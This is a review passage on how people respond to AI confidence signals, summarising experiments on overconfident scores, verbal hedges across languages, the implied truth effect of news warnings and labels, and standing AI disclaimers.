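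## How people respond to miscalibrated AI confidence

A model's answers read the same whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy, so readers can discover a mismatch only by seeing whether the answers turn out to be right. To test whether people notice, researchers have given them an AI whose confidence is deliberately too high or too low and recorded how often they take its advice.

### Ten points too confident

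Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. Without help, people got 65.1% of the photos right. The "AI" was a script with prepared answers, and it was right on 70% of the photos in every group. Only its confidence differed between groups, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. Individual confidence scores stayed within 15 points of the group's average.

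The first experiment had 126 participants, 42 for each level of confidence. They did ten practice photos and then 30 that counted, without ever learning which answers were right. With the overconfident AI, people switched to its answer on 41.3% of the photos where it was wrong, compared with 28.2% when its confidence averaged 70%. Since the AI was wrong on nine of the 30 photos, each person switched to a wrong answer about 3.7 times on average, compared with 2.5.

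Overconfident scores didn't lead people to take more of the AI's good advice. They switched to a correct answer on 26.8% of the photos where the AI was right, compared with 27.0% with the well-calibrated AI. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy by only 7.2 percentage points instead of 11.9. With underconfident scores, accuracy rose by only 6.5 points because people switched to correct answers on just 16.7% of the photos where the AI was right. They took wrong advice about as often as with calibrated scores.

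Li and colleagues report how often people did not switch to a correct answer, a "disuse rate" that was 73.0% for the well-calibrated AI. This rate appears to include photos on which participants had already picked the right city and had nothing to change, so it is probably much higher than the share of good advice they rejected. People working alone got about 65% right, so these photos probably account for most of the 73.0%.

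After the practice round, the team asked participants whether the AI seemed underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26.2%) recognised that it was overconfident, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought its confidence was appropriate. The group's trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of people with the well-calibrated version.

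Even someone with the answer key would have struggled. The AI got seven of the ten practice photos right, while its scores implied eight. By the usual test of two standard errors, a gap of ten points stands out from chance only when

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}} < 0.10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n > 84$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. Few chatbot users check 84 answers, and fewer still keep a record of how sure each one sounded.

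### Telling people about the problem

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues recruited another 126 people and told them before the practice round how well calibrated their AI was. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the page with this information and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. After each practice photo, they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. As before, they got no feedback on the 30 photos that counted.

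This time, 73.8% of the people with the overconfident AI described it correctly. Eleven of the 42 still got it wrong, even though the researchers had told them the answer.

| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switched to AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 |
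| 70% | No | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 |

Disclosure and feedback removed most of the extra reliance on wrong advice, but people also took less of the good advice. Their accuracy gain with the overconfident AI did not increase significantly. The warning that the scores were too high justified discounting the scores, but participants discounted the answers too. They rated their trust in the AI's predictions at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment, although the AI was equally accurate in both.

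Users of the underconfident AI learned that it was right more often than it claimed, which was a reason to follow it more. Yet their trust in its predictions also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, and they did not take significantly more of its correct advice. People seem to treat miscalibration in either direction as a general fault. The explanation the researchers gave users may have contributed, because it illustrated each kind of miscalibration with a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. Still, if a chatbot warned users about its overconfidence, they might reject enough good advice to cancel out the benefit of rejecting bad advice.

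Li and colleagues raised or lowered the AI's average confidence across all its answers, so their results show how people respond to an AI that is generally overconfident or underconfident. A system that accurately conveys its model's confidence would have the same effect if that model were ten points too confident throughout. The experiment doesn't show how people respond when high confidence is usually justified but an occasional confident answer is wrong.

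### Trust after a run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* comes closer to that case. Participants saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, then bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. They did this 60 times and learned the outcome after each bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

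For most of the session, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a random number between 45% and 85% when it was right, and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The paper calls these scores calibrated, but their main strength was separating right answers from wrong ones. Any of these scores above 55% meant the answer was right, and the AUROC works out at about 0.96, far above what language models achieve on factual questions. After ten such questions, the AI gave one group five wrong answers in a row with confidence between 70% and 100%. It then returned to the earlier pattern for another 45 questions.

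People who had begun to rely on the AI's confidence scores bet wrongly on five answers that were confident but wrong, then became cautious. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no confident errors, and they correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. A third group saw five right answers with confidence that was far too low, which also lowered their bets, but by less.

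The experimenters then varied the number of confident errors. The winnings in this table start from the 19th question, after the errors had ended in every group:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly up to question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
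| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on people's bets. After five or more such errors, people learned again later in the session to use the AI's confidence scores to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their bets barely rose.

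The distrust also spread from one subject to another. In sessions that mixed trivia with mathematics, the experimenters made the AI confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. A reader who catches a chatbot's confident mistakes about drug doses might start to doubt its correct answers about history.

This is partly reassuring for matched style, since people do lower their trust when they see confident errors. But participants found out about every error immediately, which chatbot users rarely do. The errors were also unusually easy to recognise afterwards, whereas real confident errors look just like the right answers around them. The study's errors came in an unbroken run, and no right answer had a score above 85%, so a very high score was itself a warning.

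### Hedges in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and people may respond to words differently than to numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with or without hedges, and could open the sources it linked. The team assigned the hedges at random, so they appeared on both right and wrong answers.

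Hedges in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but…", made people less confident in the AI's answers and less likely to agree with them. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggests they relied less on the AI's wrong answers, although they still relied on some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

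Because the hedges were random, readers could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. The improvement must have had another cause, perhaps that people thought harder or checked more. So a hedge can reduce over-reliance even when it is unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Better results from wording that matches the model's confidence would therefore not by themselves prove that the matching was responsible.

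The exact wording of an expression of confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 68% of answers that opened with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% of those that opened with "I'm quite sure it's". Part of this difference may be chance, since all the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. But a developer who treats the two phrases as interchangeable could get quite different levels of trust.

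### Reliance across languages

Translating a hedge can also change how much doubt it conveys. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with phrases expressing certainty or doubt, so the models used such phrases too. Raters sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings sorted the Llama models' phrases.

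In a separate experiment, bilingual people saw hard geography questions in English and in either French, German or Japanese (45 people per language pair). They read only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

| Language | Reliance on firm wording | Share of GPT-4o's firm answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
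| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The product, which Rathi and colleagues call "overreliance risk", estimates how often a firmly worded answer is both wrong and relied on. Nobody in the experiment accepted a wrong answer, because the replies broke off before giving an answer. The estimate also combines people's responses to geography questions with the model's errors on exams, and it assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as right ones.

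For GPT-4o, the estimated risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English. Readers rely more on the answers in Japanese, which raises the risk by a factor of 1.19, and the model's error rate is higher, which raises it by a factor of 1.32, so most of the difference comes from the model. For the smallest Llama model, the estimated risk in Japanese reached 55%, because 70% of its firm answers were wrong.

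GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak, while nearly all its English phrases were moderate or strong. But bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often, so readers may see a hedge as ordinary speech rather than a sign of doubt. If a developer chose hedges by testing them on English readers and then translated them, Japanese readers would probably trust the model's uncertain answers too much.

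The most confident wording may not always earn the most trust. Rathi and colleagues report that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025). If that holds more widely, then when wording is matched to the model's confidence, the firmest wording may add less to readers' belief in confident errors than the percentage experiments suggest.

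### When showing confidence helps

Showing people an AI's confidence can also protect them from its wrong advice. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a well-calibrated statistical model. In the first study, 50 participants saw the model's confidence as a percentage and 44 saw only its predictions. Those who saw the confidence relied less on both wrong and right advice, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of the other group.

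Some evidence more directly counters the objection to matched style. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a conversational music recommender that expressed its confidence in words and colours. Accurate confidence signals raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, though some users may still have relied on the system too little. A more informative signal need not make people accept more bad advice. But music is an easy case because listeners can judge a song for themselves, while someone asking a medical question often can't judge the answer.

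Overstated confidence might even help people who discount advice. Li and Steyvers use a formula for how strongly a reader believes an AI's answer. Under this formula, if the AI states a confidence of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1), a reader who gives that confidence half its proper weight, and has no general tendency to trust or distrust the AI, believes the answer at only 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1). The AI would have to state about 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1) for this reader to believe the answer at 0.80.

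Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) studied a system that adjusts an AI's reported confidence using human feedback. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, they concluded that uncalibrated models improve collaboration with people, but acknowledged that they had not studied how miscalibration affects people over time. Exaggerating the AI's confidence would mislead readers who don't discount it. In the photo task, exaggeration led people to take more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice. Readers who noticed the exaggeration might discount the AI's confidence even more.

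### The reader's own confidence

How people respond to an AI's confidence depends partly on their own confidence. In Ma and colleagues' first study, people whose own confidence was worse calibrated relied more on wrong advice and less on right advice (correlations of 0.34 and 0.40 with their calibration error). People found it especially hard to reach the right answer when both their own confidence and the AI's were misplaced.

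In a second study, the team tested ways to help people match their confidence in their own judgements to their accuracy. The 241 participants made the income judgements without an AI. Considering why their answer might be wrong improved their calibration, and so did feedback on whether their past confidence had been justified. Inviting them to bet on their answers made no significant difference.

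Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method for a third study, in which 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence. Those who had received feedback made better use of the AI's correct advice and performed better overall, but they didn't rely less on its wrong advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever was more confident.

Trusting whichever is more confident, the reader or the AI, is sensible as long as both are well calibrated, but it gives no protection against a confident error. Suppose a reader is 0.6 confident in the right answer and the AI is 0.9 confident in a wrong one. A reader following the rule would switch to the wrong answer, while an overconfident reader at 0.95 would keep the right one. Ma and colleagues could hardly have detected this problem, because their 20 profiles included only one wrong prediction with high confidence.

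*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's, and the effect could persist after the AI was gone. This could make most participants' confidence less accurate. A reader who comes to share an AI's unwarranted certainty may be less likely to look anything up, although the experiment did not test that directly.

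AI can distort people's view of their own performance even when it helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. In the first study, people with access to a language model scored about 3 points higher than a reference level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern was weak or absent among people using the model.

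According to Koch, a 2023 study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on an AI. Firm wording could therefore mislead an unsure reader but have little effect on an overconfident one.

### Tests of matched style on confident errors

The experiments with photos, bets and incomes all showed the AI's confidence as a percentage, while Kim et al. and Rathi et al. expressed it in words. People often misread numbers, and words are easier to understand but less exact. An AI that reports 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time is clearly overconfident. If it says "I'm fairly sure" instead, readers first have to decide what the phrase means, so they may find overconfidence even harder to notice.

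None of these five studies directly tested confident errors in answers whose wording matched the model's confidence. In the betting experiment, confident errors misled people, who then lost trust. But no group saw the same wrong answers without confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores added to people's belief. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random rather than according to the model's confidence, Rathi and colleagues' participants never saw an answer, and Steyvers and colleagues gave no separate result for confident errors.

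The puzzle experiment described earlier, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, comes closest to testing this, but its model's uncertainty predicted mistakes too poorly to give people a reason to trust the moves the model made without hedging.

In a direct test, people would use either a default chatbot or one whose wording matches the model's confidence, for long enough to learn how reliable its confident answers are. Both groups would then judge the same wrong answers that the model had been sure of. Some participants should be told whether every answer was right, and others should find out only for the answers they choose to check.

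## What readers infer when an answer carries no hedge

When AI answers sound as sure as the model is, some carry a hedge and others don't, so readers have to decide what a missing hedge means. Social media companies created a similar problem when they began putting warnings on some false news stories. Psychologists then found that a warning on one headline can make people more likely to believe other headlines without one, which they call the implied truth effect.

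### Warnings on news headlines

Inventing a false story takes less work than checking one, so fact-checkers will miss most false headlines. If a headline has no warning, perhaps nobody has checked it, or perhaps somebody has and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, use a Bayesian model to work out how this ambiguity should affect a reader. The reader has a prior belief $t$ that a headline is true, a belief $k$ about the chance that fact-checkers have looked at it, and a belief $e$ about the chance that they get it wrong if they do. If fact-checkers attach a warning whenever they judge a headline false, Bayes' rule gives

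$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{t\,(1-ke)}{t\,(1-ke) + (1-t)\,(1-k(1-e))}$$

Belief in a headline without a warning is higher than $t$ as long as fact-checkers check some headlines and are right more often than wrong. With $t = 0.50$, $k = 0.50$ and $e = 0.10$, it rises to 0.63. If the reader thinks fact-checkers check only 5% of headlines, it rises to just 0.51. If fact-checkers also mark the headlines they find true, only unchecked headlines have no mark, and belief in those should stay at $t$.

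In their first study, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, half true and half false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online in 2017. A control group saw no warnings. The other group saw Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. Participants rated accuracy on a four-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. Average ratings of headlines without a warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third as large as the drop, and they did not differ significantly between true and false headlines.

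These effects are small. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a reader who gave a false headline a 0.22 probability of being true, and knew that half of all false headlines carried a warning, should have raised that probability to 0.36 when the headline had no warning. A rise to only 0.229 would fit a reader who thought about 5% of false headlines get a warning. Many participants may not have noticed or understood the label. Of those the team asked, 21.5% said they thought the headlines without warnings had passed a check.

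The second study, with 1,568 people in 2019, used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. It also explained the stamps beforehand, and asked people whether they would consider sharing each story instead of how accurate it was. A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on some true headlines as well. The figures show how often people said they would consider sharing:

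| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The implied truth effect was larger this time, and the "TRUE" stamps eliminated it, as the model predicts. The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check also fell, from 38.3% to 16.0%. However, people were less willing to share unstamped headlines than when there were no stamps at all, which the model doesn't predict. People may also avoid sharing a headline because they worry about looking foolish, so sharing rates don't directly measure what they thought was true.

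Warnings could even increase belief in false headlines overall if they cover too few of them. Let $s$ be the share of false headlines that get a warning, $W$ the drop for those headlines and $I$ the rise for the rest. The two effects cancel when

$$sW = (1-s)\,I, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s = \frac{I}{W+I}$$

This break-even point is about 26% based on the effects in the first study, and about 32% based on those in the second. Pennycook and colleagues give it as roughly a third. They note that the implied truth effect may shrink if people realise that most headlines go unchecked. It would have to shrink for readers who knew how much the fact-checkers catch, because their average belief in false items can't rise, as in the earlier example of the hundred answers. That average can rise only if readers overestimate how much the fact-checkers catch.

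### Later studies of labels

Labels on AI-generated images had a similar effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each pairing a claim with an image. Half the claims were true and half the images were AI-generated, in every combination. Labelling the AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims paired with them. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims paired with unlabelled, human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims paired with labelled ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it only indicated that the image was AI-generated.

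*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments that did not find that labelling some headlines raises the ratings of unlabelled ones. In the first, with 1,976 Americans, neither "AI-generated" nor "False" labels significantly changed the ratings of unlabelled headlines. Because the "False" labels covered every false headline, that condition could test only unlabelled true headlines. In the second, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, ratings of unlabelled headlines were 0.04 points higher on a six-point scale when other headlines carried an AI label (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11).

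This is weak evidence against an implied truth effect. The effect in Pennycook and colleagues' first study would be about 0.06 points on this scale, well inside the interval. The AI label itself lowered ratings by only 0.11 points, so there was little direct effect that could cause a side effect. Altay and Gilardi also told everyone in the second experiment, including the control group, that any AI-generated headlines would be labeled. That group saw no labels and may have concluded that humans had written every headline, which would have hidden the effect.

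Warnings can also spread doubt instead of trust. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment in which general warnings about misinformation reduced belief in true news as well as false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hoes and colleagues, that all three ways of fighting misinformation they tested also made people more suspicious of authentic information. Hedges could make a chatbot's other answers more believable if they work like specific warnings, or less believable if readers take them as a sign that the chatbot is generally unreliable.

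### When a missing mark is good evidence

Under matched style, the developer estimates the model's confidence in every answer, so a reader who knows how the system works can safely infer from a missing hedge that the confidence was high enough not to need one. A headline without a warning, by contrast, may be one that nobody checked.

Inferring that the answer is more likely to be right requires something further. The model must hedge a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, on the kind of question the reader is asking. The same test works for warnings and labels:

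| Setting | Wrong or false items with a mark | Right or true items with a mark | Right among all items | Right among unmarked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, first study | 50% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Headlines, "FALSE" stamps only | 75% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Headlines, "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Labels on AI-generated images | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The hundred answers under matched style | 80% | 23% | 70% | 90% |

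In the two settings where only false headlines carried a warning, the unlabelled ones were more likely to be true, so people were right to believe them a little more. In the image experiment, unlabelled posts were no more likely to be true than labelled ones, so people who believed them more because they had no label were mistaken. A chatbot user would make the same mistake by trusting unhedged answers on a subject where the model's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy. She and colleagues found such a subject in specialist medicine.

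Even when readers are justified in inferring that an unhedged answer is reliable, they also end up trusting the unhedged answers that are wrong, like the six confident errors in the hundred-answer example. Similarly, when "FALSE" was the only stamp used, four false headlines had no stamp and so looked the same as the 16 true ones.

"TRUE" stamps helped by separating headlines that had passed a check from those nobody had checked. Adding "I'm confident" to a chatbot's confident answers would not work as well, because nobody has checked those answers and the words would appear on confident errors too. The closest equivalent to an unchecked headline is an answer on a subject where nobody has tested whether the model's confidence is informative. A developer could mark those answers so that readers don't mistake them for answers on subjects where it has been tested.

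### How much a missing hedge tells readers today

Most current chatbots do not use matched style, so a missing hedge carries less information than in the hundred-answer example. *Wrong with Confidence*, the study cited earlier, measured how much less. It tested five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download): Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model answered 142 complete factual questions and the same questions with a crucial detail removed. For example, a question about the tribe that Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

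The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A missing hedge therefore justifies raising belief that an answer is correct only from about 56% to 60%. A hedge is more informative, since it should lower that belief from about 56% to 36%, but only about one answer in six had one.

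Readers who take a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is right will be misled more often when the question is incomplete. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. They guessed on the rest, and their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed. The published rates imply that about 65% of unhedged answers to complete questions were right, but only about 51% of those to incomplete ones. A user who left out a detail without noticing would have no warning that an unhedged answer was almost as likely to be wrong as right.

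Several features of the study make these numbers less certain:

- **What counted as a hedge.** The raters put words such as "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. Some of the "unhedged" errors therefore contained a mild warning, and careful readers might do better than the figures suggest. The two raters agreed only moderately on this measure at first and re-scored it once.
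- **Relabelled answers.** Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The team later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, using an AI tool to help with the review, and published the original labels. This was probably the right decision, since a reply such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" isn't a wrong answer. Leaving these replies in would probably have made hedges look like better signs of error than they are.
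- **Little or no reasoning.** The three reasoning models ran on their lowest reasoning setting, and the two Gemma models with thinking turned off. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. More reasoning could change both the accuracy and the wording.
- **The choice of questions.** Some came from a test designed to trick models, and 14 referred to answer options that the models never saw. Ordinary questions would probably produce a lower error rate.

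The study also measured only what the models wrote, because the service that ran them returned no token probabilities. Its results therefore describe the models' default style. If a model's wording matched its internal confidence, and that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, a missing hedge should be stronger evidence that the answer is right.

People rely on unhedged answers much more often than these figures justify. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that explicitly expressed certainty. When an answer was hedged, they looked it up about 90% of the time. The questions and models differed from those in *Wrong with Confidence*, and someone who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right might sensibly rely on it if looking it up is a nuisance. Still, a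 rate near 90% fits the earlier evidence that people read plain statements as confident.

Heavy reliance on plain answers leaves less room for an implied truth effect than there was with headlines. Suppose people rely on 90% of unhedged errors and 10% of hedged ones, and the model hedges a quarter of its errors, as these five did. Their average reliance on wrong answers is then

$$0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.70$$

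The hedges would increase reliance on wrong answers overall only if people relied on fewer than 70% of the errors of a chatbot that never hedged. Participants in the puzzle study accepted 78% of the AI's wrong moves when they saw only its ordinary messages. The task was different, but the result suggests that even today's patchy hedging reduces trust in wrong answers on average, though it could still raise trust in the errors that carry no hedge.

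The system's record also affects what people infer from its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, when the system's wording was well calibrated, people learned what it meant within about 20 rounds. When the system was overconfident, people relied on its confident wrong answers 73% of the time on average, and they also began to rely on wrong answers that carried hedges. So if confident answers often turn out wrong, people may stop treating hedges as warnings.

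### Highlighted words and hedged messages

Some systems highlight the uncertain words or phrases in an answer. A reader might assume that somebody has checked the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which offers a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns designers about this risk but does not test it on readers. The danger is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample, because the claim then stays unmarked.

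Experiments that highlight uncertain words have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier work in which highlighting reduced over-reliance when people searched for information. But in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more overall, without making them better at detecting its errors. People may have taken the unmarked words as verified, which would be an implied truth effect, or they may have assumed that a system with such detailed markings must be careful. Overall agreement can't distinguish these explanations, because people accept or reject the whole answer, including the marked words.

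Readers may also misunderstand what the marks are for. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* points out that a highlight often reflects doubt about the next word rather than about the claim. A model may be uncertain whether to write "big" or "large" while being confident of the fact. Other systems use highlights to mark evidence instead of doubt. *HoT* (2025) had models highlight the facts in a question that supported their answer. This helped people check answers faster but also made them more inclined to accept an answer as correct. A reader used to such highlights could easily mistake one that marks doubt for one that marks evidence.

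None of these experiments tested whether people believe a chatbot's unhedged factual answers more when it hedges its other answers. The closest test is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, where 210 people read recorded exchanges with an AI about puzzle moves and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. Different groups judged the same moves, and messages with and without hedges were almost the same length, so neither the moves nor the length explains the differences between groups.

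The results given earlier were mixed. Participants accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often when hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which is consistent with an implied truth effect. They accepted them less often when the researchers hedged only wrong moves, even though a missing hedge was then evidence that a move was right. That drop looks more like the general suspicion that some misinformation warnings produce. Participants were also judging someone else's recorded exchange, so their choices didn't affect what the AI did next.

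## Uniform hedging compared with matched style

Uniform hedging attaches the same caution to every answer, so readers can't draw conclusions from a missing hedge. Its simplest form is a standing disclaimer, such as "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", which appeared in Hugging Face's chatbot in 2024. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a page of design guidance, cites this example and advises developers to test such measures on their own users, because they can backfire.

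### For and against the same caution everywhere

Yona and colleagues object that uniform hedging "provides no signal". The missing signal matters most when a reader has little time. In the hundred-answer example, a reader who can check only 40 answers would find 24 of the 30 errors under matched style by checking the hedged ones. Under uniform hedging, the reader can only pick answers at random and would find 12 errors on average.

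Readers may also learn to ignore a hedge that never varies, and most people don't need to be reminded that AI can be wrong. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

The main argument for uniform hedging is that it avoids implying that some answers are safe, as matched style does by leaving them unhedged. On a subject like specialist medicine, where the model's confidence was close to useless, readers would have no good reason to trust the unhedged answers more. Uniform hedging would lose nothing there, and it needs no estimate of the model's confidence. A hedge can also make readers more careful without being informative, as Kim and colleagues' randomly placed hedges did.

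With uniform hedging, the developer still has to decide how cautious the answers should sound. That requires knowing the average error rate, though not which answers are wrong. A hedge that suits a 30% error rate is too mild for a subject where half the answers are wrong.

### How people respond to standing disclaimers

The main experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a disclaimer on a chatbot's answers. The 400 participants answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which was randomly either right or wrong, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

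On the law school questions, people resisted wrong advice 56% of the time with the disclaimer and 44% without it. They also followed correct advice slightly more often with the disclaimer (71% against 66%), though that difference could easily be chance. The ratio of the rate of following correct advice to the rate of following wrong advice was 1.62 with the disclaimer and 1.17 without it (p = 0.04).

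Another group saw the same advice with uncertain words highlighted according to the model's token probabilities. They resisted wrong advice 62% of the time but followed only 52% of the correct advice, and their ratio of 1.35 was not significantly better than the control group's. The static disclaimer therefore did at least as well as the highlighting. On the jar estimates, however, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. Because the study tested three interventions on two tasks, one p-value of 0.04 is modest evidence.

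A single warning can also work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and was always wrong about one type of sample. In the second experiment, with 198 participants, half first read that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or erroneous recommendations. On the samples where the AI was wrong, the error rate depended on whether it missed the disease or reported it falsely:

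| AI's mistake | Error rate, no warning | Error rate, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the disease falsely | 35% | 15% |
| Missed the disease | 24% | 19% |

The warning had a significant effect overall, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of mistake. Warned participants did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. They also made fewer of these errors on 25 more images they classified without the AI. But in a third experiment, people with the AI and the warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

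Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people deal with AI errors and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a study they cite by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, countermeasures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific AI-generated falsehoods.

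The difference may be whether people can find the right answer themselves once they are cautious. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples could see the right answer, and someone who reread a law school question had a fair chance of working it out, but looking more closely at a jar of jellybeans doesn't help much. If this is right, a disclaimer will help readers least when they ask about things they can't judge, unless it also gets them to look the answer up. None of these studies tested that explanation directly.

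It is also unclear how long a disclaimer's effect lasts, and chatbot users may see the same one for years. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns of alarm fatigue, where people stop noticing a warning they see constantly, but its participants saw the disclaimer only four times. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the warning's effect did not fade significantly over the session, but the task took only about 14 minutes.

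In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found signs of such fatigue. In this small exploratory survey, 52 people rated short advisory texts, and the disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, about the same as those who saw one, which suggests that the question didn't measure much. More interestingly, some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. That would defeat the disclaimer's purpose, though the evidence is only a few written comments.

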